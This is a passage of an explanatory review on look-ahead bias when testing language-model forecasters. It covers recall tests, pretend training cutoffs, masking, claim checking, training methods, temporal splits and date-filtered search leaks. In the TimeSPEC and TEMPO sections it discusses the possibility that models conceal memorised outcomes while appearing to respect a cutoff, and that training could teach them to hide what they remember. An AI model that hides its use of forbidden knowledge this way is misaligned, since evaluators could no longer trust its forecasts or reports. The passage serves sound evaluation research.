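A model has almost certainly memorised something about a set of outcomes if it recalls them more accurately than a date-limited model does on the same questions, and luck is unlikely to explain the difference. A model that fails to recall them may still have memorised them, so the recall a test finds is a lower bound on what the model can recall.

A model that fails a recall test may still have some memory of the outcome. Another prompt might succeed. GPT-4o recalled Apple's share price better when the prompt included two earlier prices, which suggests that wording matters. A model that writes out its reasoning may also retrieve facts that it misses when it has to answer in one word. And a memory too vague to pass a recall test can still improve a forecast.

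Sample size also limits what this test can rule out. If a model recalls none of 100 outcomes, its true rate of recall for that prompt could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In Vivalt's study of unpublished experiments, the models did not flag the results of any of the 39 papers as known, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 7 per cent. The study's dates and its search for earlier releases are stronger evidence that the models had not read the results than the models' failure to recognise them.

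A defensible check combines several tests and should be centred on a date-only probe that asks for the target in the same form as the forecast, in several wordings. A fixed date-limited model should answer the same questions. The check also needs two control groups. The first is famous outcomes that the model almost certainly knows, because if the probe doesn't detect recall of these, its failure to detect recall elsewhere means little. The second is outcomes from after the training cutoff. If the model appears to recall those, the probe is measuring its guesses or leanings.

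If the corpus is open, the evaluator should also search it for the outcome and drop any target whose answer turns up. If recall varies enough across questions, the regression of Gao, Jiang and Yan can help show whether recall affects the forecasts. The evaluator has good reason to distrust a document that the model completes exactly, but should not trust one just because the model fails to complete it.

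If these tests find nothing, the accurate description is "no recall detected", given with the number of questions and the prompts. The result applies only to the model version and settings tested, so these should be the ones used for the forecasts.

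## Hiding names and dates, or telling the model to forget

An evaluator who finds that a model has memorised a target can't always choose another one. For example, a central bank that wants to know how well a model forecasts GDP has to test it on GDP. The evaluator can still try to keep what the model memorised out of the forecast by telling the model to ignore it, removing names and dates from the input, or changing how the model produces its answer.

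### Pretend cutoffs

The easiest approach is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for American GDP growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023, with a pretend cutoff of December 2010. They put the instruction in the system message (a developer's standing instructions to the model), in the question, or in both. The table gives the share of answers on the correct side of 2.5 per cent growth, with the number of answers in brackets.

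| Where the instruction appeared | Correct, 1990–2010 | Correct, 2011–2023 | Quarters unanswered, 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message only | 97.6% (83) | 98.0% (50) | 1 |
| Question only | 98.8% (83) | 66.7% (18) | 32 |
| Both | 97.6% (83) | 69.2% (13) | 38 |

The instruction had no visible effect when it appeared only in the system message. GPT-4o's average error after the pretend cutoff was 0.05 percentage points, which no real forecaster could match. When the question repeated the instruction, GPT-4o mostly declined to answer, and about a third of its remaining answers were wrong. That looks more like following the instruction, but it leaves few forecasts to score.

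Lopez-Lira and colleagues contrast the 98 per cent with an accuracy of 40 per cent after GPT-4o's real cutoff. The 40 per cent comes from their date-only probe, which covered only six quarters after that cutoff. No whole number of quarters is 40 per cent of six, so the figure is probably two correct out of five, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 5 to 85 per cent.

Their test on the S&P 500 has far more data. For each day, they told GPT-4o to use only information from before that day. It still got the direction of the index right on 70 per cent of 8,460 days before its real cutoff, compared with 81 per cent without the instruction. After the real cutoff, it was right on 42 per cent of days. The instruction therefore reduced recall but left much of it in place.

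### Simulated and real ignorance

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, compared pretended ignorance with real ignorance. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 resolved before every model's training cutoff and 276 after every cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was before all the outcomes. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets.

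The instruction closed only 48 per cent of the gap in Brier scores between the two sets. It closed 91 per cent for business questions but 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because people write so much about elections and wars. The remaining gap averaged 0.064 for the six ordinary models and 0.086 for the three "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through problems at length.

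Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, which suggests that the later questions were not harder. But the human forecasters had current news when each question opened, while the models had to answer every question as if it were January 2023. A model that did this perfectly would have been forecasting up to about 15 months ahead in the earlier set and at least two years ahead in the later one. Some gap could therefore remain without leakage.

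A comparison of two models avoids this problem. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, with a cutoff around the end of that year, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither model's training text could have covered, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 against DeepSeek's 0.23. DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions therefore probably came from its later training text.

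Reading a model's written reasoning does not reliably reveal the leak. An automatic check found that over 98 per cent of the reasoning contained no reference to later events, yet the gap persisted. In one case, a Gemini model forecasting whether Russia and Ukraine would reach a lasting ceasefire by January 2024 gave a historical rate of 10 to 20 per cent, then answered 4 per cent. The lower figure might reflect good judgement about that war or memory of the outcome, and the reasoning does not show which.

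The wording of the instruction does matter. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested pretend cutoffs on three kinds of information that a model should ignore and found both potential and limits. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) improved compliance in three models with prompts based on recall. The gains were largest for counterfactual questions, where the forbidden knowledge affects the answer only through cause and effect. This is encouraging for forecasting because leaks often take that form. But an answer can comply with the cutoff and still differ from the one given by a model that had never learned the later facts.

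### The same figures with another date

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, kept the economic statistics fixed and changed the date. In one prompt, they set the date as May 2005, gave an interest rate of 3.0 per cent, GDP growth of 3.6 per cent and inflation of 3.5 per cent, and asked for the interest rate a year later. In the other, they gave the same figures but set the date as February 2030. In both, they told the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. A model that followed this instruction would have the same information about both dates, so its forecasts should be the same.

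The researchers repeated this for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with forecasts of interest rates, inflation and GDP growth. They collected 100 forecasts for each date and version from each of three open-weight models (models anyone can download). All three models failed for all three variables, even after a correction for the number of comparisons. The differences were largest around the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, every model gave lower forecasts under the real date than under the fake one.

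These failures are better evidence that the model did not follow instructions than that it used information from after the as-of date. In an ordinary backtest set in November 2008, a model may legitimately use information about the financial crisis. Here it was not supposed to, because the pretend cutoff was three years earlier. Eliseev and Seleznev read a sample of the answers and found few direct references to events after the as-of date.

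They also ran a version in which the pretend cutoff matched the as-of date. The models failed again. In one clear leak, an inflation forecast by Alibaba's Qwen3 with an as-of date of August 2008 cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

Models might also respond to dates for reasons unrelated to memory. To check, the researchers moved the pretend cutoff to August 2025, near the models' release, and varied the date as far as 2035. The forecasts shifted somewhat, and some of Qwen3's followed the seasons. But the shifts were mostly smaller than those between the real and fake dates, so sensitivity to dates alone does not explain the main result. Passing the test would not have ruled out leakage, since the same later knowledge could affect both forecasts equally.

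### What a constrained forecast can reveal

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that no instruction of this kind can solve the problem, even if the forecasts get worse. Their argument has four premises:

1. The evaluator wants the answer that a model with parameters *θₜ*, trained only on information up to the as-of date, would have given.
2. The evaluator sees only the answers of the existing model, with parameters *θ*.
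3. An instruction changes the model's input but not *θ*, so whatever the model has memorised is still there.
4. Any answer could arise either because the instruction worked or because it failed.

The model's answer is therefore compatible with any answer it might have given had it never read about the outcome. Suppose a model that has read about Britain's 2023 recession is told to ignore everything after February 2023. If it gives the recession a probability of 0.95, it may have reasoned well or recalled the outcome. If it gives 0.3, it may have made a genuine forecasting error, or it may have recalled the outcome and reproduced the kind of forecast people made at the time.

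The logic is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the researchers' claim that constrained answers carry "zero information", because the fourth premise lists possibilities without their likelihoods. If a model's constrained forecasts of 1,000 past events were exactly as accurate as its forecasts of new ones, concealment would still be possible. But the model would have to fake just the right amount of error, and it seems more likely that the memory had little effect.

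The argument is also lopsided in practice. Outputs alone can show that an instruction failed, as the 98 per cent accuracy on GDP growth does, but they can't show that it succeeded. For that, an evaluator needs something from outside the constrained forecasts:

- **A model that really is ignorant.** A date-limited model approximates *θₜ* directly, although it also needs similar size and training for a fair comparison.
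- **Outcomes the model cannot have learned.** Asking about these under the same instruction, as Li and colleagues did, gives an estimate of the average leak but not of the leak in any one forecast.
- **Evidence from inside the model.** If researchers could trace which stored facts produced an answer, they could check whether the outcome was among them. Eliseev and Seleznev regard the systematic detection of such hidden influences as an unsolved problem.

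### Masking names and dates

Masking removes names, dates or numbers from an input so that the model cannot tell which case it describes. Dates are particularly worth removing. Jia gave models monthly snapshots of economic data and measured how much more often they predicted falling markets in crisis months than in calm ones. Adding only the date to a masked snapshot widened this difference in all six 2026 models, but in none of the three 2024 models with usable results.

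Jia also relabelled the snapshots with dates five and a half years away from the true ones. The newer models' pessimism tended to follow the false date rather than the data. Models that cannot reliably follow an instruction to forget therefore seem to accept a false date readily, and they then use what they remember from that period.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked chief executives' opening statements from earnings calls using entity neutering, a method Engelberg and colleagues developed. A language model replaces the names, places, times, products and figures with placeholders such as "name_x" and "number_a". The evaluator then gives the masked text to the forecasting model and, in a separate prompt, asks it to identify the company and the date.

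Lopez-Lira and colleagues put headlines through the same steps, but also tried a more drastic version. They had GPT-4o rewrite "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico" as a general sentence about a firm gaining revenue from new consumers, and then masked that sentence.

#### The case for masking

Engelberg and colleagues, who defend masking, found that masked text gave similar sentiment ratings to the original and predicted returns about as well. If so, masking removes little useful information, and the results from the original text did not depend heavily on the model recognising the company.

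Glasserman and Lin found that anonymised headlines predicted returns better than the originals during the period covered by the model's training. They attribute this to distraction, meaning that a model's general knowledge of a company can distort how it reads news about that company. With the name visible, it might take a bad headline about an admired firm too lightly.

That result does not rule out leakage. A company's name can raise accuracy by triggering the model's memory and lower it by distracting the model, and the comparison measures only the net effect. If distraction lowers accuracy by 3 points and leakage raises it by 2, masking the name raises accuracy by 1 point even though the original score was contaminated. Similar scores before and after masking don't rule out leakage either, because the model may have recognised the company both times.

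Lopez-Lira and colleagues accept that masking can work if it meets two conditions. The first, future-invariance, requires that later training text not change the answer to the masked question. The second, detectable skill, requires the model to beat a baseline on masked cases from before its cutoff. If it doesn't, an evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks ability or the masking removed too much.

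Even then, the masked test may measure something different. If a model that didn't know the outcome would give the same answer with or without masking, the evaluator recovers the original forecast. Otherwise, the test still shows an ability to forecast, but only on anonymous cases.

#### Seeing through the mask

GPT-4o often recognised masked earnings calls. One began with remarks about shipping delays, retail orders and a change in tax law, and GPT-4o correctly identified the company as the furniture company Ethan Allen and the date as the first quarter of 2018. The table covers calls from 2006 to 2023.

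| Company or group | Calls | Company correct | Year correct | Quarter and year correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 74 | 100% | 96% | 93% |
| Meta | 49 | 100% | 73% | 2% |
| Microsoft | 73 | 100% | 62% | 1% |
| Amazon | 75 | 85% | 31% | 4% |
| Large companies | 593 | 66% | 45% | 8% |
| Medium companies | 586 | 41% | 40% | 7% |
| Small companies | 466 | 31% | 33% | 6% |

The low figures in the last column probably understate how well GPT-4o could date the calls. For Meta, it named the right year 73 per cent of the time, so picking the quarter at random should have got both right about 18 per cent of the time, not 2 per cent. GPT-4o may have named the quarter that the results covered, while the researchers recorded the quarter in which the call took place. Apple's unusual financial year makes the two quarter numbers the same, which would explain why Apple is the exception.

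Masking works better on short texts. From a single masked headline, GPT-4o identified companies in the largest tenth by market value 7.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 per cent for random guessing and 7.0 per cent for always naming the company with the most headlines. But given at least ten headlines about one company from the same month, it identified the seven technology giants 70 per cent of the time.

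The evidence that the rewritten headlines still reveal the company or its industry is mixed. GPT-4o recognised Apple in 46 per cent of them, but Nvidia in only 0.6 per cent. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also say that it could identify the industry far more often than chance. That is true for consumer companies, where it was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing among five groups. Across all five groups, however, their counts give an accuracy of about 25 per cent, and always answering "other" would have been right 52 per cent of the time.

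If the model can recognise the company from the anonymised text, the text still contains the information needed to retrieve the outcome. The evaluator can then no longer assume future-invariance, even if the model does not use this recognition while forecasting. As with other recall tests, a failure to recognise the company is weaker evidence.

More thorough masking makes recognition harder but also removes information useful for forecasting. For example, "A smartphone maker reported weak demand in China in late 2018" is informative but easy to identify as Apple. If it is masked further to "A company reported weak demand", it could describe almost any company and is little help in predicting the outcome. Masking is therefore best suited to short, routine news about companies that few people write about.

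### Checking every claim

Another approach is to let the model answer and then remove whatever it should not have known. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, built a system called TimeSPEC that works in five steps:

1. A model searches for documents from before the as-of date and drafts a forecast with its reasons.
2. A checker splits the reasons into single claims and looks up when each one could first have been publicly known.
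3. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again with different queries and writes a new draft.
4. The checker examines the new draft in the same way.
5. A model makes the final forecast from the question and the approved claims only.

To measure leakage, the researchers weight each claim by how much it moves the forecast. They show the model different combinations of claims and calculate each claim's average effect, known as its Shapley value. If *φᵢ* is the effect of claim *i*, and *ℓᵢ* is 1 when the claim is too recent and 0 otherwise, then

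leakage = Σ|*φᵢ*|*ℓᵢ* / Σ|*φᵢ*|.

If three claims have effects of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first is too recent, leakage is 60 per cent. The table gives this measure and the Brier score for 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Instruction and self-review | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
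| Date-filtered search | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

Searching improved the scores but introduced new leaks, because web pages can show the wrong date or change after publication. TimeSPEC removed 83 to 89 per cent of the leakage found with search alone, but worsened the Brier score by 0.003 to 0.015.

The drop in score was larger on a task designed to be nearly impossible without hindsight. Qwen3.5 had to rank five companies by their share returns from December 2019 to June 2020, using only what people knew on 1 December 2019, before the pandemic. A random order scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1. The model scored 0.704 with only an instruction and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. Leakage fell from 26 to 12 per cent. On 100 Supreme Court cases, leakage halved but the score hardly changed.

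TimeSPEC cannot distinguish forgetting from concealment. The model that makes the final forecast has the same parameters as before, so it can still remember the outcome even though it reads only approved claims. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method blocks leaked knowledge rather than removing it. The 0.613 result is a warning sign, since they write that any model that ranks these shares well is probably using later knowledge.

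### Training a model to respect the date

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, tried to train a model not to use facts from after a forecast's date. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They argue that erasing facts would not work, because a fact from 2021 must not be used in a forecast set in 2020 but can be used in one set in 2022.

For each training question, the model writes a group of answers, each with a list of dated evidence. If any answer in the group cites something too recent, the whole group is rewarded only for avoiding leaks. An answer with *n* leaked claims receives

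reward = *e*^(−0.5*n*),

so a clean answer gets 1, an answer with one leak gets 0.61 and an answer with two gets 0.37. The reward depends on accuracy only when every answer in the group is clean. This prevents the model from trading a few leaks for a better forecast.

The table compares each model with an instruction alone and after TEMPO training. Leakage here is the plain share of claims that are too recent. The last column gives the *untrained* model's score on outcomes after its cutoff.

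| Task and model | Leakage | Score | Untrained model, new outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share returns, Qwen3-30B | 5.4% → 2.5% | 0.584 → 0.625 | 0.476 |
| Share returns, Qwen3.5-35B | 12.7% → 2.4% | 0.690 → 0.630 | 0.497 |
| Athletes' salaries, Qwen3-30B | 8.1% → 3.7% | 0.607 → 0.658 | 0.454 |
| Athletes' salaries, Qwen3.5-35B | 11.9% → 1.7% | 0.558 → 0.631 | 0.549 |
| Court cases, Qwen3-30B | 2.2% → 0.7% | 0.757 → 0.804 | 0.707 |
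| Court cases, Qwen3.5-35B | 2.1% → 0.6% | 0.675 → 0.741 | 0.647 |

Leakage fell in all six cases and the score rose in five. Zhang and Stadie take the advantage over the last column as confirmation that the models are genuinely predicting, but the training could also have taught them to hide what they remember. The leakage measure covers only the dates of claims that the model writes down. Once those claims show no leakage, the reward is higher for correct answers however the model reaches them, and the models may have memorised the outcomes of the training questions too.

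This worry applies to the share returns, which cover the same pandemic months as the TimeSPEC test. The TEMPO-trained models scored about 0.63 on them, while the untrained models scored about 0.5 on new outcomes. The trained models might have learned something useful about which companies tend to do well, but hidden memory of the pandemic is at least as plausible. Testing the trained models on new outcomes would help to settle this. If their scores fell to around 0.5, most of their apparent skill would probably be memory.

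### Adjusting the output probabilities

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, leave the large model unchanged and correct its word choices with two small ones. They train one small model on text to forget, such as text from after 2010, and the other on text to retain. Let *P* be the large model's probability for the next word, *p* the "forget" model's probability and *q* the "retain" model's. The adjusted probability is proportional to

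*P* × (*q*/*p*)^*α*,

where *α* sets the strength of the correction. Words that the forget model favours become less likely, and words that both small models treat alike stay as they were.

Suppose the large model gives "rose" a probability of 0.8 and "fell" 0.2. The forget model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and the retain model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With *α* = 1, the products are 0.40 and 0.35, so the adjusted probabilities are about 0.53 and 0.47. A second version bans the words whose scores in the forget model most exceed their scores in the retain model.

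Merchant and Levy tested this on company mergers that Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had memorised. Using two helpers with 4 billion parameters each, they significantly reduced recall of the chosen mergers, with almost no loss on a standard test of general knowledge. They calculate that the helpers add about 30 per cent to the computation for each answer. The correction can fail if the small models use a different answer format, because the difference between them then reflects formatting rather than knowledge.

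By design, the method only hides what the large model has learned, since the model's parameters do not change. It could still serve a backtest if the adjusted answers matched those of a model that had never read the later text. One of Merchant and Levy's tests allows that comparison, because the benchmark includes a model retrained from scratch without the text to be forgotten. Their method came at least as close to that model as earlier methods did.

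That test used a collection of news articles, not everything written after a certain date. The correction may also miss obscure outcomes that only the large model has memorised. The investment experiment reversed the direction of a backtest by suppressing reports on two airlines from 2014 to 2016 and keeping those from 2022 to 2024. This changed the model's choice of shares, but nobody has yet tested whether the method can hide several years of later events from a forecast.

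## Splitting test data by date

In a temporal split, the evaluator keeps only test items whose outcomes became public after the model's training cutoff, so that the model cannot have read them during training. The method works with any model, but it depends on knowing when the outcome first became public and when the training text ends, and either date can be wrong.

### Which date must come after which

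Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, a system for reusing old forecasting questions, state the rule in one line. Let *κ* be the model's training cutoff, *χ* the as-of date and *τ* the resolution date. A question is admissible for that model only if

*κ* ≤ *χ* < *τ*.

If the training cutoff *κ* falls after the as-of date *χ*, the training text includes news published after *χ*. If *χ* falls on or after *τ*, the answer was already public on the day of the supposed forecast.

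*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) includes a question that shows how the rule works. The as-of date is 1 July 2026, and the model must say whether the first estimate of British GDP growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6 per cent first published for the first quarter. Suppose a developer gives its model's cutoff as 31 March 2026.

1. **Find the day the outcome became public.** The quarter ended on 30 June, but the ONS published its estimate on 13 August, so 13 August is the date that counts.
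2. **Find the model's stated cutoff.** Here it is 31 March.
3. **Add a safety gap.** Three months takes the assumed end of the training text to 30 June.
4. **Compare the assumed end with the as-of date.** 30 June comes before 1 July, so the question passes.
5. **Apply the as-of date to everything else the model sees.** Any article or search result must date from before 1 July.

If the stated cutoff were 31 May, the same gap would run to 31 August. The ONS release came before that date, so the evaluator would drop the question, which would have passed without a gap.

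The date a question was written matters much less than the date its outcome became known. For a model with a cutoff of 31 July 2026, a question written in January about the August GDP release is free of leaked outcomes, because the figure did not exist when training ended. A question written in October about an election held in May is contaminated, because the result was known before the cutoff. Sorting by writing date would wrongly exclude the GDP question and keep the election question.

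News of an outcome can also appear before the recorded resolution date. For a question about a race in Monaco, Ma and colleagues found a report dated the day before the question officially resolved, when their models could still search for it. They kept the question, because removing items after looking at the answers would have changed the sample.

### Why the cutoff is uncertain

A model's effective cutoff, the date at which its knowledge ends, can differ by months from the one its developer states. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish a cutoff to warn users that later answers may be unreliable, not to help evaluators separate training data from test data. The stated date may cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from raw text. Later stages use newer material, such as users' preferences between answers, which can contain a little news.

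Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and its answer reported no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since people were already discussing a visit in October, but an evaluator who relied on the first answer would have had no warning that the model might have knowledge from after its stated cutoff.

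A model hosted by its developer can also change after release. Most developers don't change a released version's parameters, according to Paleka and colleagues, but they can still edit the system message. For example, the system message in Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included the name of the president who took office in January 2025, for a model with a November 2024 cutoff.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimate models' effective cutoffs by testing them on news events. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions, and selected by hand 1,713 whose answers were hard to know in advance, about seven a week. One question was who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. A grading model scored each answer from 0 to 2. An algorithm called PELT then divided the scores, in date order,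 into stretches with different averages. PELT adds a penalty for each extra division, so it should mark abrupt drops but not small fluctuations.

The table compares the drops with the stated cutoffs and with the dates models give when prompted. For GPT-4o, both of those dates come from Paleka and colleagues.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Detected drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
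| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | – | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | August 2024 | – | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Asking the model is clearly no use. Grok-4 was a year out, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, was nearly three.

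Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops may have had its main training end at the earlier one and a lighter update run to the later one. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. But their results cast doubt on this explanation, because five models from four developers have their first drop within the same eight days of February 2023, and four companies are unlikely to have all ended a training stage then. A shared source of web text, or a run of harder questions from that date on, seems more plausible.

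A temporal split depends only on the end of the last stage, and the method errs towards dates that are too early, which risks testing a model on events it has read about. It finds what Pęzik and colleagues call the earliest probable cutoff, but an evaluator needs the latest possible one. With seven questions a week, a month has about thirty. A model that had read about one in fifty later events would probably answer none or one of the thirty correctly, which would hardly change the average. Developers also train models to decline questions about recent events. GPT-4o declined 99 per cent of the questions after its drop, so its score there is weak evidence of what it had learned. For GPT-OSS-120B, an evaluator should therefore count from the stated cutoff of July 2024, not the detected one of September 2023.

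Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months or using the model's release date, since training cannot include text written after release. Wang and colleagues relied on stated cutoffs, and most of their models came out after the as-of date of 1 July 2026. As a check, they had the models forecast without search. The best model's Brier score was about 0.20, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50 per cent. That rules out widespread recall, but a model with no forecasting skill could still reach 0.20 by remembering about a fifth of the outcomes.

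### How many questions are left

The later a model's cutoff, the fewer questions can be used to test it. Ma and colleagues' 300 questions resolved between 12 March and 21 September 2026, and all 27 of their model configurations had a recorded cutoff of 10 March or earlier, so every question could be used. A model with a cutoff at the end of July would have about 80 questions left if the resolution dates were spread evenly, and none if the test also required a three-month gap between cutoff and resolution.

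A standard formula gives the smallest true difference that a test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × *s*/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of questions and *s* is the standard deviation, from question to question, of the difference between two forecasters' scores. A tournament run by Metaculus in spring 2026 supplies a realistic *s*. A team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professional forecasters by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. An interval that wide implies an *s* of about 18 points. The Brier rows below use assumed values of *s*. When a test compares one model's scores on two separate sets of questions, both sets contribute noise, which multiplies the result by √2.

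| Comparison | 50 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two forecasters on the same questions, Metaculus points (*s* = 18) | 7 | 3 |
| Two forecasters on the same questions, Brier score (*s* = 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| One model on two sets of this size each, Brier score (*s* = 0.3) | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Fifty questions are therefore enough to identify a very poor forecaster but not to rank good ones. To confirm a true gap of 1.25 points, Metaculus would need roughly 1,600 questions, or about sixteen tournaments of about 100 questions each. The last row applies to comparisons of scores before and after a training cutoff. Even with 300 questions on each side, such a test will often miss leakage that shifts the score by 0.05. Zhang and Stadie have developed formal estimators for the separate problem of interpreting such a difference.

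Asking the same questions repeatedly helps only a little, because it averages out a model's own randomness without adding outcomes. Ma and colleagues put each question to each configuration three times, which gave 24,300 predictions but only 300 outcomes. Even then, Claude Opus 4.6's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.3 points on their 100-point scale, with an interval from −2.7 to 3.4.

### Live tests

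A live test records forecasts before the outcomes exist, so evaluators do not have to trust a model's stated training cutoff. Karger and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, built a public ranking that uses only questions whose answers are unknown when forecasts are submitted. Under the current procedure, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, each round has 500 questions, half from forecasting sites and prediction markets and half generated from data series. Developers have one day to upload their forecasts. The institute begins scoring after 14 days and adds a system to the main ranking after 50. For the data-series questions, the ForecastBench (2025) slides list horizons from 7 days to 10 years, so some forecasts made now will not be resolved until the 2030s.

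When ForecastBench began, expert human forecasters clearly beat the best language model. By July 2026 that lead had gone, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments). The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them (*p* = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. This means the data are compatible with equal accuracy but don't establish it.

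The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, on different questions, and the institute adjusts for difficulty to compare them with today's models. Good Judgment objects to this extrapolation in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* and adds that developers can now train for the data-series questions, whose form and sources are public. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but the institute itself lists the extrapolation as a caveat and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

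Metaculus avoids the problem by giving people and bots the same questions in the same season and hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team trailed the professionals by 20 points per question. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that it fell to 0.26 in the summer (*p* = 0.935). The improvement since 2025 is far too large to be noise, but the change between spring and summer could be noise. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer.

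Economic statistics suit live testing because their release dates are known in advance. Zhao and colleagues had four models with web search forecast sixteen American indicators every hour until each official release, from December 2025 to May 2026. They scored the forecasts by how well the implied surprises explained the stock market's reaction, on a scale where 0 equals the consensus of professional economists and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.004, a tie with the economists, and the other three models scored below zero. When the researchers kept the models forecasting for five days after a release, the forecasts jumped to the published figure, so a test run even slightly late would have measured whether the models could look up the answer.

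Hourly forecasting also makes the sample look larger than it is. In one part of the study, GPT-5 placed 1,423 simulated bets that all depended on one number, a single quarter's GDP growth.

Live tests produce results slowly and cannot be repeated. The spring Metaculus tournament opened on 7 January and included questions that resolved as late as May. Wilson published the summer results on 1 December. A developer with a new model has to wait for new questions, and Wang and colleagues note that scores from different periods are not comparable because the questions differ. Many evaluators therefore use past questions from after the model's cutoff. *FinForesight* tests whether scores on such questions agree with live scores under different search rules.

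### Search results from after the as-of date

A correct split keeps the outcome out of the model's parameters, but a model with a search engine can still look it up. Evaluators usually try to prevent this by limiting the search to pages from before the as-of date.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They collected about 100 Google results per question with the date filter on, and had a language model check each page for later information. A third of the pages contained it. For 71 per cent of the questions, at least one page revealed or strongly hinted at the outcome, and for 41 per cent, at least one page stated it outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81 and 55 per cent.

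The leaks took four forms:

- **Updated pages.** A database of missile tests dated from 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches until 2023.
- **Sidebars.** A 2016 article was itself harmless, but the links beside it included news of a North Korean launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Telling omissions.** A timeline of relations between America and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

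Pages with rolling content are a particular problem for financial forecasts. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of Yahoo Finance's price history for Apple, which has an old address and date but always includes the latest prices.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect by giving a model different groups of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025.

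| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages with strong hints or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

An improvement of 0.13 is very large for forecasting, but it is not the average effect of a leaky search. The researchers chose questions for which they had already found a page with the answer, and they gave the model only the leaked pages, without the dozens of harmless ones around them. If 41 per cent of questions gained 0.13 and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be about 0.055.

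*OWE-Bench* (2026) found a similar figure using a different method. A model forecasting 150 resolved Polymarket questions beat the market price by 0.052 when its searches had only a date filter. It matched the market when its search service was limited to stored copies of pages from before the as-of date. An evaluator who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model could forecast better than traders.

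Questions about short-lived events may be even more exposed. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded what four search services returned for 150 open betting-market questions in September 2026, then repeated the searches once the outcomes were known. Despite date filters, the later results effectively revealed the outcome for up to 92 per cent of the questions.

Even a page that has never changed can reveal later events through its rank in search results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only in the pandemic. Checking the page's date does not prevent this kind of leak.

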